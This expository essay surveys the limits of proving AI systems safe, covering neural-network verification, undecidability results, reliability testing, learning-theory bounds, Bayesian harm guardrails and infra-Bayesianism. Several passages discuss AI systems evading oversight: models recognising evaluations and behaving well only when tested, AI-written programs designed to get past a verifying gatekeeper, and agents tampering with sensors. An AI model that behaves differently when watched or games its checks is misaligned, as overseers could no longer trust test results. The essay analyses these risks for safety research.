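One quick method calculates a range for each unit separately. For these readings, a is between 0 and 0.5, and b is between 0 and 0.25. The score is therefore at least 0.5 + 0 − 0.75 = −0.25. This doesn't prove that the vehicle will brake, because it wouldn't brake at a score of −0.25. The bound is this low because the method combines the smallest value of a with the largest value of b, which no single reading produces together.

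A more exact method looks separately at each combination of units that are on or off:

- Up to 0.25 m, both units are zero and the score is 0.5.
- From 0.25 to 0.5 m, only a is on. The score is 0.25 + x, which is at least 0.5.
- From 0.5 to 0.75 m, both are on. The score is 1.75 − 2x, which is at least 0.25.

The score is always positive, so the vehicle always brakes. These three cases cover infinitely many readings. But each extra unit can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 units could have up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰.

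In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs, that output turning advice to help a drone avoid another aircraft. Their method avoids examining most combinations of active and inactive ReLUs. They proved, for instance, that the networks they checked for this property never output "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. They also found an input for which one network violated a desired property.

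For larger networks, researchers usually prove something weaker. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes a method that classifies many copies of an image, each with different random noise, and takes the most common answer. Using an image classifier with about 25 million adjustable numbers, the researchers showed that for 49% of the test images, the answer was correct and no alteration below a certain size would change it. An alteration of that size, spread evenly over the picture, changes each colour value by about 0.1% of its range. Each guarantee has a small chance of being wrong because it depends on a random sample.

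Language models are based on a kind of network called a transformer. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proves lower bounds on how accurately 151 very small transformers pick the largest of a few numbers. The proofs were shorter when the researchers understood how the network did this.

Nobody appears to have proved anything comparable about what a leading language model will write. This is difficult partly because such models are thousands of times larger than the image classifier, and partly because "never gives harmful advice" has no exact definition, unlike "picks the largest number".

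Tegmark proposes verifying a program extracted from the network instead of the network itself. In his 2023 talk, he described training a network to add binary numbers and then automatically extracting the algorithm it had learned as a Python program. He and his colleagues used the verification language Dafny to prove that this algorithm adds any two numbers correctly. The proof applies only to the extracted program, so users have to run that program in place of the network. Tegmark thinks that most of a language model's parameters store facts, and that researchers could separate out the much smaller part that contains algorithms and prove things about it. Addition is an easy test of this idea because people already knew what the algorithm should do.

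Even the best of these proofs relies on physical assumptions. Yudkowsky and colleagues call a computer chip an "almost perfectly deterministic" environment, but a chip can still fail, and if it computes 3b incorrectly, the vehicle may not brake. Many verifiers also treat the numbers in a network as exact, whereas computers round them. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) shows that an attacker can use this rounding to find inputs that violate a supposedly proven property.

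### A limit that has nothing to do with induction

Hume's problem affects even a one-line program, because nobody can prove that the computer will still work tomorrow. People often confuse this problem with a second limit, which would apply even if the hardware were perfect, the laws of nature never changed, and we had all the code.

Suppose someone has written a checker that can always tell, for any program, whether that program will ever perform some forbidden action. Take any program Q and write a new one:

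1. Simulate Q, without letting it affect anything outside the simulation.
2. If Q finishes, perform the forbidden action.

The new program performs the forbidden action exactly when Q finishes. We could therefore use the checker to determine whether any given program eventually finishes or runs forever. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program, so the checker cannot exist. If such an algorithm existed, we could write a program that runs the algorithm on itself, then runs forever if the result is "finishes" and stops if the result is "runs forever". The result would be wrong either way.

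In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved a general version. No algorithm can decide, for all programs, any property of their behaviour that some programs have and others lack. The proof replaces "perform the forbidden action" with "behave like a program that has the property". (If a program that does nothing already has the property, we use one that lacks it.)

Alfonseca and colleagues applied this result to AI in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021) and concluded that nobody can ensure that a superintelligent system is safe. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, objects that Rice's theorem rules out only a procedure that works for every program, whereas engineers want to know about particular programs. For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is easy to predict. Similarly, people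 can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement.

CSER is right that Rice's theorem doesn't imply that any particular AI system is impossible to verify. But there are particular programs, including short ones, that nobody can verify at present. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, describes a program that checks the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on, and opens a safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. According to Goldbach's conjecture, no such number exists, and mathematicians have found none below 4 × 10¹⁸. They haven't proved the conjecture, though, so nobody can yet prove that the program will never open the safe.

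### Four recent extensions

Several authors have recently tried to derive stronger limits on verifying AI. Three of the four works discussed here, including Pérez-Acle's, are single-author preprints that do not appear to have been peer reviewed. Panigrahy and Sharan published the fourth in the proceedings of a 2026 conference, and they thank anonymous reviewers in it.

Pérez-Acle considers a gatekeeper that reads programs written by an AI system and approves or rejects them with machine-checkable evidence. If the requirement is "never open the safe", the gatekeeper can eventually catch every violation by running the program, but no finite record shows that a program will never open the safe. If the requirement is "eventually answer every request", no general method can confirm either compliance or violation. Any set of correct approval rules also fails to approve some safe program about as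 long as the rules. That program searches for evidence that the rules approve it and opens the safe if it finds any. Correct rules can't approve it, so it never opens the safe.

These results assume that programs can run indefinitely. With a time limit, the gatekeeper can run the program until the limit. However, Pérez-Acle proves that no checker that is always right can be much faster than this in the worst case, because a program can run the checker on itself and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts. The finite memory of real computers doesn't help much, because a machine with only 100 bits of memory has about 10³⁰ possible states.

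Such programs seem to be rare unless someone writes them on purpose. Pérez-Acle tested 2.2 million random programs, and 1.6% broke the rule about the safe. Running each program for eight steps missed about 30% of the violators among the longest programs, but running them for 128 steps missed none. This is only partly reassuring, because a capable AI system, unlike a random generator, might design its programs to get past a gatekeeper.

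Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, prove that no AI system can be accurate, be trusted and have human-level reasoning all at once. A system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, though it may reply "don't know". It is trusted if people assume that it is accurate. It has human-level reasoning if it can solve every problem to which a human has a provably correct solution. One of these problems is telling whether a program always finishes.

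Their proof constructs a program G that takes as input another program P and a record of the AI system's work on P. If the record is genuine and ends with the verdict that P always finishes, G runs P on the same input and then outputs something different from P's output. Otherwise G stops immediately. If the AI system is accurate, G always finishes. But an accurate system can never give that verdict about G, because giving G its own code and the record as input would then produce an output that differs from itself. Anyone who assumes the system is accurate can therefore prove that G always finishes, even though the system can't report it. A similar argument applies to whether a program ever enters a harmful state.

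The theorem is correct under these definitions, but they are very strict. A system that solved every problem anyone cared about and replied "don't know" only to programs like G would not count as having human-level reasoning. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that their result concerns the worst case and that such a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in the preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, assumes that a general AI can carry out any computation and can change itself in an open-ended way. Gumbau Mezquita uses Rice's theorem to argue that no algorithm can decide, for every such system, whether it will stay safe after its next change. The author accepts that a single fixed, finite system can be checked in principle, though perhaps not in a reasonable time, and concludes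 that only a system that has stopped changing its behaviour can have a lasting certificate of safety.

That conclusion is too strong for particular systems. For example, the warehouse vehicle could be steered by a learned planner that rewrites its own code every night, with a short program that the planner can't alter between it and the motors. Every hundredth of a second, this program reads the distance to the nearest obstacle. If the reading is 0.75 m or less, it sends the brake command, whatever the planner has requested. A proof about the short program covers every possible planner, including one that gets stuck and never produces an output, so the guarantee about the brake command still holds as the vehicle learns new routes. Gumbau Mezquita regards protective designs like this as sacrifices, some of which limit how freely the system can modify itself, though this one does so only by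 keeping a few lines of code fixed.

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) defines the complexity of a piece of data as the length of the shortest program that outputs it. The preprint proves that for any fixed formal system, there is a level n above which the system cannot prove the combined statement "this action complies with the policy, and its description has complexity greater than n". It concludes that no verifier can certify every compliant action above a given level of complexity.

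This doesn't follow, because a verifier only has to prove the first half of the combined statement. The second half makes the combined statement unprovable, and Gregory Chaitin had already shown in 1974 that a formal system can't prove such claims about high complexity. Suppose the vehicle's log contains a reading of 0.62 m, a brake command and a million random digits from a faulty sensor. The log's complexity is very high, but a single comparison proves that the vehicle obeyed the rule to brake at 0.75 m or less. Hasan recommends attaching a proof to each action instead of relying on a fixed verifier. That may be good engineering, but it wouldn't avoid the supposed limit, since each attached proof also has to be written in some formal system.

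### Programs built to be proved

Even if no checker can handle every program, engineers can write programs that one can handle. Linux does something like this with small programs that users want to run inside its kernel. As Pérez-Acle explains, a verifier admits only those it can prove safe and rejects the rest, including some that are safe. In proof-carrying code, whoever supplies a program must also supply a proof, so the checker doesn't have to find one. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out either method, because neither has to classify every program correctly.

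Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. They argued that a superintelligent system might run any program, so ensuring its safety would require a checker that works on all programs. CSER answers that engineers could design the system not to run arbitrary programs, and that the problems people want solved don't require it. This answer was easier to defend in 2021, before AI agents routinely wrote and ran programs. Developers could still require each program to pass a verifier first, but the agent would then be unable to use any program that the verifier couldn't prove safe.

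Developers may not want to restrict themselves to designs that can be proved correct. Nintil's *On the possible futility of friendly AI research* predicts that superintelligence will emerge unexpectedly while someone is experimenting with advanced machine-learning code, rather than from a design proved correct in advance. Rice's theorem does not support this prediction, which is about how people do research. But if the prediction is right, it will be of little use that a provable design is possible.

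MIRI suggested a compromise in which only the top layer of an AI system, the part that controls the rest, would be simple enough to verify. The short braking program is a layer of this kind. It works because one number, the distance to the obstacle, determines when it should overrule the planner. A similar layer for a chatbot would have to recognise harmful advice in any text the chatbot might produce, and nobody knows how to write that test in a form a verifier could use.

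## What can be proved from data

Even without a formal test for harmful advice, people can read a sample of a chatbot's replies and judge them. Many guarantees start from a sample like this instead of a description of the world, and use a theorem to connect the sample to cases nobody has seen. Each of these theorems assumes something about how the unseen cases resemble the sample, so none of them solves Hume's problem of induction.

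### Testing without failures

Suppose the warehouse vehicle has the same unknown probability p of failing on every run, and the runs are independent. The chance of n successes in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After n runs without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that p is at most about 3/n. If p were any higher, fewer than one tester in twenty would see n runs without a failure. For 10,000 successful runs, the limit is about 3 in 10,000.

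That may be good enough for a vehicle whose failures are minor collisions with shelves, but critical systems on civil aircraft are usually required to have less than one catastrophic failure in 10⁹ hours. By the same rule, supporting that figure would take 3 × 10⁹ hours of testing without a failure, or about 342,000 years. The requirement is reasonable, because even at this rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*).

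Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, calculated how long testers would wait to see a single failure. A system that fails with probability 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour flight runs for 1,141,550 years on average before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the wait to 114 years, but these systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten.

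The two NASA researchers also considered a way round the problem, in which testers fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one experiment, a program's chance of failing on each input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% over six versions. If that trend continued, the program would be reliable enough after about 17 fixes. But finding the last of those bugs would take 42 years, even if the program handled only one input a minute in use and testers ran it a thousand times faster.

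Another approach is to have three teams write the program separately and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million executions, and the failures are independent, then two or more fail together about three times in a trillion. At one execution per second, that is a failure probability of about 10⁻⁸ per hour. Without independence, the hourly probability could be anywhere from zero to about 10⁻². Testers would have to show that the versions almost never fail together, which takes about as long as testing the whole system. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which separately written versions failed together more often than independence would allow, partly because some inputs are hard for every team.

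Their own calculation is a continuous version of Bayes and Laplace's and gives much the same result. An observer who starts out ignorant of the failure rate should give the system an even chance of running without failure for as long as it already has. Someone who wants an even chance of a million hours without failure, but will test for only a thousand, must more or less believe in that figure before testing begins.

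Testing a program is much more informative if there is already some reason to think that it never fails, as with the exceptionless law about transistors. A proof might provide such a reason. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini wrote that evidence of the absence of bugs supports a "probability of perfection" rather than a low failure rate.

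The same review found the basic conclusion from 1993 still valid, although faster computers had made very long simulated tests possible. Those tests are only as reliable as the simulator and the method used to judge whether each result was correct. This problem is extreme for chatbots. A billion conversations without harm would support an upper limit of three harmful conversations in a billion, and a popular chatbot can have a billion conversations fairly quickly. But nobody can read them all, and harm that happens weeks after a conversation doesn't appear in the log. If another program does the checking, the limit applies only to what that program classifies as harm.

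### Guarantees for learned predictors

Testing assesses a finished product. Learning theory also covers products chosen because they did well on the data. This case is harder because the best of many candidates may have done well only by chance.

Suppose the warehouse installs a camera, and a program has to tell from photographs whether the floor is wet. Its developers have N candidate rules and n labelled photographs. For any single rule, the chance that its error rate on the photographs is more than ε below its true error rate is at most e^(−2nε²). The chance that this happens to at least one of the N rules is at most N times as large. Setting that product equal to δ and solving for ε gives a *generalisation bound*. With probability at least 1 − δ, every one of the rules satisfies

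true error ≤ error on the sample + √((ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

With 1,000 rules, 10,000 photographs and δ = 0.05, the last term is about 0.022. A rule that got 1% of the photographs wrong therefore has a true error rate of at most about 3.2%.

The bound holds whatever the photographs look like, even if none of the rules is right. But the photographs must be independent samples from one distribution, and "true error" means the error rate on further photographs from that distribution. If the developers took all the photographs in summer, the bound doesn't apply to wet floors in winter light.

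For large networks, this version of the bound is useless. An image classifier with 25 million 32-bit adjustable numbers has 2 to the power of 800 million possible settings. With a million training images, the last term is about 17, although no error rate can exceed 1. Researchers have found tighter bounds for some networks. In practice, most developers set aside some data for a final test, which reduces N to 1. With 10,000 fresh photographs, the last term is 0.012 however large the network is, provided that nobody used those photographs to choose the rule.

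*Conformal prediction*, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, attaches a margin of error to each prediction. Suppose the engineer has measured 99 stopping distances, and the longest was 0.72 m. If all 100 stops, including the next one, are equally likely to be the longest, then the next has at most a 1% chance of exceeding 0.72 m. In general, let s₁, …, sₙ be the sizes of a predictor's past errors, sorted from smallest to largest, and let k be (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. Then

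P(the next error is at most sₖ) ≥ 1 − α.

The predictor can be a neural network that nobody understands. The guarantee needs only *exchangeability*, which means that the order of the results doesn't affect their probability. Bayes and Laplace's calculation relies on the same assumption. Exchangeability is weaker than independence, but tyre wear is enough to break it, because it makes later stops longer than earlier ones.

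The coverage is also an average over all stops. If one stop in a hundred is on a wet floor, the margin could be too small on every wet floor and still be large enough 99% of the time. The method is also limited by the number of test stops. If the engineer asks for 99.9% coverage after only 99 stops, k is 100, but there is no hundredth measurement, so the method gives no upper limit on the stopping distance.

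A third result drops the requirement that future cases resemble past ones in any simple way. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff described an ideal predictor that considers every hypothesis a computer program can express. A hypothesis μ whose shortest program is K(μ) bits long gets a weight of about 2 to the power of −K(μ), so simple hypotheses count for most. Let Mₜ be the probability that the predictor gives to the next bit of data being 1, and let μₜ be the true probability. Then

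Σ E[(Mₜ − μₜ)²] ≤ ½ K(μ) ln 2,

where E is the average over what might happen and the sum runs over all future time. The proof uses the fact that the true hypothesis is part of the mixture. The predictor gives any sequence of data at least 2 to the power of −K(μ) times its true probability, so it can fall behind the truth only by a fixed amount in total.

If the true law takes 1,000 bits to write down, the sum is at most about 347. So over an infinite future, the predictor can be wrong by 0.1 or more on at most about 35,000 occasions on average. This bound holds even for dated laws, like the one under which transistors stop working at the end of 2030. But it doesn't limit when the errors happen. If the dated law is true, the predictor may well be badly wrong in January 2031 and recover afterwards.

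The theorem assumes that the predictor's class of hypotheses includes the true one. Solomonoff's class is enormous, but no computer can run his predictor, because that would require determining which programs finish. A real learner has to use a much smaller class, which may well not include the true hypothesis about a world that contains people, other AI systems and the learner itself.

### No free lunch

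Such theorems may seem to conflict with the *no-free-lunch theorems*, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s. Those results are often taken to show that no learning method is better than any other.

*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates the theorems with a simple example. On each of three mornings, someone predicts whether their oatmeal will be tasty. There are eight possible sequences of tasty and not tasty. Any prediction method makes no mistakes in one of these sequences, one mistake in three, two mistakes in three, and three mistakes in one. Averaged over all eight, every method is wrong half the time, including one that always predicts the opposite of what has happened so far.

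The same holds for choosing between learning methods. Developers often use *cross-validation*, which means testing each method on data kept back from training and choosing the one that does best. Someone else could choose the one that does worst. Wolpert argued in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) that we have no a priori basis for preferring one scientist's hypothesis to another's when they use different selection methods.

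Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that the average over all eight sequences isn't neutral, because treating them all as equally likely rules out learning from the start, as it did with the sequences of transistor tests. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008), a survey of the field, also concludes that learning is possible only if one excludes such artificial cases. Wolpert had argued that users of an algorithm had to show that the real distribution suits it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that Wolpert himself needed to justify a distribution and hadn't done so.

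They accept a weaker result that doesn't depend on an average. For every method that takes only data as input, there is some situation in which it does badly and another method does well. But they argue that many standard methods take both data and a model, meaning a set of hypotheses that the user thinks worth considering. A Bayesian calculation, for example, gives no answer until someone supplies a prior. We can't expect such a method to succeed everywhere, but we can expect it to do as well as possible relative to the model. Cross-validation meets this standard, while a method that picks whichever candidate does worst on held-out data doesn't.

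The generalisation bound can hold for every distribution because it limits only the difference between the error on the sample and the true error. It does not guarantee that either error will be small. For example, if wet floors looked exactly like dry ones, every rule would do badly on the sample photographs as well as in use, and the developers would see the problem.

So the guarantees of learning theory are conditional on, among other things, the user's model. Sterkenburg and Grünwald admit that the model also needs justifying, and that this may lead to the same regress that critics found in Norton's theory. They still see progress, because the assumptions are local. A developer has to defend a claim about photographs of floors, which is easier than defending the uniformity of nature.

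### A bound on the probability of harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes how this kind of theorem might be used to build a guardrail that checks each of an AI system's proposed actions and blocks it if the probability of harm might be too high. The true probability depends on which theory of the world is correct, and nobody knows that.

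Suppose a vehicle's manoeuvre causes a collision once in a thousand attempts on a dry floor and nine times in ten on a wet one. If the guardrail assigns a 99% probability to the floor being dry and 1% to it being wet, the average risk is about 1%. A guardrail with a 5% threshold would allow the manoeuvre, and if the floor is wet, the vehicle will probably crash. Bengio and colleagues propose using the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible to estimate the risk. Here, that theory is that the floor is wet, so the estimated risk is 90% and the guardrail would block the manoeuvre.

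They need to define "plausible" so that the true theory is very likely to count. Their guardrail ranks the theories from most to least probable given the data. It keeps a theory if that theory has at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all those above it. Let δ be the chance of error that we are willing to accept. If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every moment and for every action,

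true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm under any theory kept.

The proof relies on the fact that evidence rarely makes the probability of the true theory fall far. If we divide 1 by that probability, the result doesn't rise on average as evidence comes in. Bengio and colleagues compare it to the price of a share on which nobody can expect to make money. The chance that such a price ever reaches twenty times its starting value is at most one in twenty. So with probability at least 95%, the true theory's probability never falls below a twentieth of its prior value. If it started at 0.01, the guardrail has to keep every theory with a probability of at least 0.0005.

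This result doesn't require independent samples. If the samples are independent and come from one distribution, a simpler rule is enough. The guardrail can use the single theory with the highest product of probability and predicted harm, and from some point on, that theory's prediction will be at least as high as the true risk. The theorem doesn't give that point, so nobody would know when the guarantee had started.

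Both versions assume that the true theory is on the list with a prior above zero. The appendix gives an example of what can happen otherwise, in which a learner watches tosses of a fair coin but considers only two theories, that the coin lands heads 60% of the time and that it lands heads 40% of the time. The learner will keep alternating between being almost certain of one theory and almost certain of the other, however many tosses it sees.

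Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a simulated gambling machine with ten levers. Ten yes-or-no features describe each lever, and a hidden list determines which features pay. The agent knows the features but has to learn which of 1,024 possible lists is in use. If a payout exceeds a limit, the machine explodes and the game ends, so the most profitable levers are also the most dangerous. Each game lasted at most 25 turns, and the researchers ran 10,000 games for each guardrail.

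With α close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, and the agent rarely died but earned little reward. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions, and the agent often died. At values in between, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the average risk, sometimes with less reward and more deaths. Even a guardrail given the true probabilities, which would normally be unavailable, let many agents die when it allowed a 10% risk on each turn, because taking that risk 25 times is fatal about 93% of the time.

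These results are less encouraging than the theorem. Each of the 1,024 lists started with a probability of about 0.001, so 95% confidence requires an α below about 0.00005, and the theorem guarantees nothing for an α above 0.001. The proof therefore covers only the extremely cautious settings. The experiment also couldn't test the most doubtful assumption, that the true theory is on the list, because the researchers had made sure it was.

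Bengio and colleagues list other unsolved problems. Calculating the probabilities exactly is too slow for realistic theories, and if a neural network estimates them instead, the agent may learn to exploit the network's mistakes. Natural-language descriptions of harm also have to be turned into statements that can be assigned a probability. Another problem arises when one theory predicts when harm happens and another predicts when the sensors *record* harm. As with the dated law, no amount of data can show which theory is right while the sensors work, because both fit equally well. A cautious enough guardrail would take both theories into account, and might then block the first attempt to tamper with the sensors.

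*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by several of the same researchers, continues this work. It proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own, and that could serve as a guardrail for other systems. The proposal is a research plan, and it still requires a good enough set of theories.

### Why acting is harder than predicting

Solomonoff's predictor learns from whatever happens, whereas an agent learns only about the actions it tries. The bound on the predictor's errors also doesn't account for their consequences, and some of an agent's mistakes are permanent. For example, a vehicle that drives off a loading dock while testing where a ramp leads can't use what it learned on the next trip.

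Many theorems about learning agents avoid the problem by assuming that the agent can always get back to where it was. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, asked what happens without this assumption. They considered agents that receive a reward between 0 and 1 at each step and are "asymptotically optimal", meaning that they are guaranteed, in any environment a computer could simulate, to eventually do as well as possible from whatever situation they are then in. This standard is modest, since an agent that has fallen into a pit and can't get out can still meet it by doing as well as possible inside the pit.

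They proved that, with probability 1, such an agent will either be destroyed or lose the ability to bring about its own destruction. They call the latter being incapacitated, since an agent that can act freely in a dangerous world can usually find some way to destroy itself. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Suppose the agent tries some course of action only finitely often and then gives it up for good.
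2. There is a possible environment that has looked exactly like the real one so far, but in which trying that action once more would bring the maximum reward forever.
3. The agent's guarantee covers that environment too, so it can't give the action up. It must try everything again and again, without end.
4. If one of those actions has at least some fixed chance ε of destroying the agent whenever it tries it, the chance of surviving k attempts is at most (1 − ε)ᵏ, which approaches zero.

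The theorem assumes that the real environment never offers near-perfect rewards forever, because an agent that had found such rewards could stop exploring. One of the researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly by jumping from high enough. He never tried, but an asymptotically optimal agent would have to, in order to find out what it might be missing.

The result concerns a guarantee that covers every computable environment over infinite time, so it doesn't imply that practical learning systems will soon destroy themselves. It also doesn't apply to an agent that gives up this guarantee. For example, Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI, which chooses actions using a mixture of hypotheses like Solomonoff's, may decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk, but it is then not guaranteed to find the best course of action.

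Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which explores only by letting a mentor choose its actions. They prove that in the long run it does at least as well as the mentor and asks for help less and less often. In a simple simulated environment, it did better than both its mentor and the asymptotically optimal agents. This exploration is safe only if the mentor avoids dangerous actions, so the mentor must already know which actions are dangerous.

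### When the sample stops being representative

An aircraft's control software meets much the same physics in service as in tests, but an AI system that deals with people may meet different conditions because people can change how they behave around it. Drivers may get used to self-driving cars, and workers who find that the warehouse vehicle always stops in time may start stepping in front of it at distances that never occurred during testing. The new stops are then no longer exchangeable with the old ones. Updates cause a similar problem. Littlewood and Strigini note that a bad fix could make a program less reliable by any amount, so a developer who retrains a model every month can't simply add this month's successful tests to last month's.

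Some users also choose their inputs to cause a failure. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous instructions in reply to one ordinary request in ten million. Testers who sampled 30 million ordinary requests and found nothing wrong could truthfully report that its failure rate is probably no higher than one in ten million. But an attacker who discovers wording that triggers the failure can send it repeatedly and post it online for others. The statistical guarantee doesn't cover this attack because it applies only to randomly sampled requests. A proof like the one about the 0.75 m braking rule doesn't have this weakness, because it covers every reading the sensor could produce.

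The system itself may also be able to tell a test from real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues asked language models which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts, drawn from 61 datasets, came from tests and which came from real use. Given one random example of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group and 50% for guessing.

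Recognising a test isn't the same as behaving differently in one. But suppose that a model does harm with probability q in real use, and that in tests it behaves well whenever it recognises the test, which it does with probability d. The testers then see harm with a probability of only q(1 − d). After n tests without harm, their limit on q is no longer 3/n but

3 / (n(1 − d)).

If the model recognises nine tests in ten, the testers need ten times as many tests, and if it recognises all of them, no number is enough. The testers would also have to know d, and a model that hides its behaviour in tests might also hide how well it recognises them. Sampling from real use would solve the problem, since the model would have no test to recognise, but any failure the testers found would already have happened to a real user.

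## Guarantees that cover many possible worlds

Learning from a sample works only if new cases resemble the old ones in some way. But if an engineer can prove that the vehicle stops in time on every floor it might drive on, she doesn't have to estimate how often the warehouse floor is wet. Her proof covers a whole set of possible worlds, and she doesn't need to know which one is real. This is the main technical answer to the objection that nobody knows the world well enough to prove anything about it.

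### One threshold for every floor

The threshold of 1.59 m, calculated earlier for a wet floor where full braking gives only 1.5 m/s², also works on any floor with better grip. The engineer therefore needs to assume only that full braking gives between 1.5 and 4 m/s². A vehicle that brakes at a reading of 1.59 m avoids the rack on every floor in that range.

However, the new threshold usually makes the vehicle stop too early. On a dry floor it stops about 0.9 m from the rack, whereas with the old threshold of 0.75 m it would have stopped within about 5 cm. A vehicle whose robot arm reaches half a metre can no longer take anything off the shelf.

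The engineer's model is a *sound overapproximation*, which means that it includes every behaviour the real system can have, and possibly more. For example, it includes a floor whose grip jumps between the two extremes a hundred times during a single stop, which no real floor does. The proof covers this case too, because a vehicle that always slows at 1.5 m/s² or more never needs more than 1.53 m to stop.

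Let R be the set of things that can really happen, and M the set of things the model allows. If R lies inside M and everything in M meets the specification, then everything in R does too. A verifier can prove that everything in M meets the specification, but whether R lies inside M depends on what the world is like.

A model of this kind can raise false alarms. Suppose that braking in this warehouse never falls below 2 m/s². A threshold of 1.3 m would then be safe, but a verifier that uses the range from 1.5 to 4 m/s² would reject it because of a collision that could happen only with braking below 2 m/s².

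Overapproximation can also make a calculation possible. Suppose the engineer divides the last 20 m before the rack into 200 bins of 10 cm each and considers the vehicle's position every twentieth of a second. At no more than 2 m/s, the vehicle travels at most 10 cm in that time, so it either stays in its bin or enters the next one. A computer can check 200 bins one by one, which it couldn't do with infinitely many positions. The coarse model is sound because it can match every move of the real vehicle. However, it overestimates how far a slow vehicle can travel. A vehicle moving at 1 cm/s takes ten seconds to cross a bin, but the model doesn't record where in the bin the vehicle is, so it allows the vehicle to enter a new bin every twentieth of a second. Dalrymple and colleagues call a coarse model that can match every move of the real system a "sound abstraction", and their definition also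 covers systems that behave randomly.

### Allowing for people

In computer science, a *nondeterministic* model allows several possible next events without assigning them probabilities. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people this way because they doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both highly accurate and understandable. The model specifies a class of possible behaviours for each person, and the verifier has to check the specification against all of them.

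Suppose a worker may walk in any direction and turn whenever she likes, but never moves faster than 1.5 m/s. The specification is that the vehicle must stop before it touches her. On the worst floor in the range, the vehicle takes 1.43 s to stop. In that time it travels 1.53 m, and she can walk 2.15 m towards it. Adding the sensor error to these distances means the vehicle has to brake whenever she is within 3.74 m.

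The proof doesn't depend on what the worker wants or where she is looking. But the vehicle also brakes when she is walking away from it, and the guarantee doesn't cover a worker who runs. To cover someone running at 5 m/s, the engineer would have to increase the distance to 8.75 m, and the vehicle might then hardly ever move in a busy warehouse.

### Sets of probabilities

Nondeterminism treats a freak accident the same as an everyday event. Engineers often know something about the probabilities, but not enough to justify a single number. According to *Learning Probabilities* (2019), the most widespread way to model this Knightian uncertainty is to represent what someone knows as a set of probability measures.

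Suppose the engineer is confident that the chance of a wet floor on any morning is at most 30%, but has no basis for choosing a figure within that range. The vehicle can take a fast route, worth 10 points on a dry floor and −20 on a wet one, or a slow route, worth 4 points on either. If the chance of a wet floor is p, the fast route is worth 10 − 30p points on average. Someone who settles on 10% expects 7 points from the fast route and takes it. Someone who considers the whole range plans for the worst case, 30%, where the fast route is worth only 1 point on average, and takes the slow route. If roof repairs lowered the upper limit to 10%, both would take the fast route.

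A closed, convex set of probability distributions is a *credal set*. "Closed" means that it includes its own boundary, and "convex" that it includes every mixture of its members. The lowest average value of an outcome f across a credal set C is the *lower expectation*:

lower expectation of f = minimum, over all P in C, of E_P[f].

Choosing the action with the highest lower expectation is called the *maximin* rule. (*Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* uses losses instead of gains, so there it is the minimax rule.) A safety proof depends on the *highest* probability of harm across the set. If that probability is below 1%, the guarantee holds whichever member of the set is correct.

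A Bayesian might instead spread probability evenly over all the values from 0 to 30%. The average is then 15%, which makes the fast route worth 5.5 points, so the vehicle takes it. But the 15% comes from the choice to spread probability evenly when the true value is unknown, and nothing in the evidence supports it.

### Infra-Bayesianism

Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel extended these ideas to agents that learn. Their theory, *infra-Bayesianism*, covers cases where the true description of the world may not be among those the agent considers, which nLab's *infra-Bayesianism* calls the nonrealizable setting. Solomonoff's predictor and Bengio's cautious guardrail both require the true description to be among those they consider. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* presents infra-Bayesianism as a solution to the problem of nonrealizability.

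The solution is to allow hypotheses that describe only part of the world. Suppose that a leak wets the floor on a random 10% of nights, and that a cleaner also washes it on nights he chooses. A Bayesian agent needs a hypothesis that predicts the cleaner, but an infra-Bayesian agent can use the hypothesis "the roof leaks with probability 10% each night, and the cleaner may do anything". This can be true even if no theory the agent could write down predicts him. The agent then has Knightian uncertainty over a set of environments, which, according to the same introduction, is not a probability distribution over them. The agent still has to be right about the leak, because if the roof leaks on 40% of nights, the true world is outside the set.

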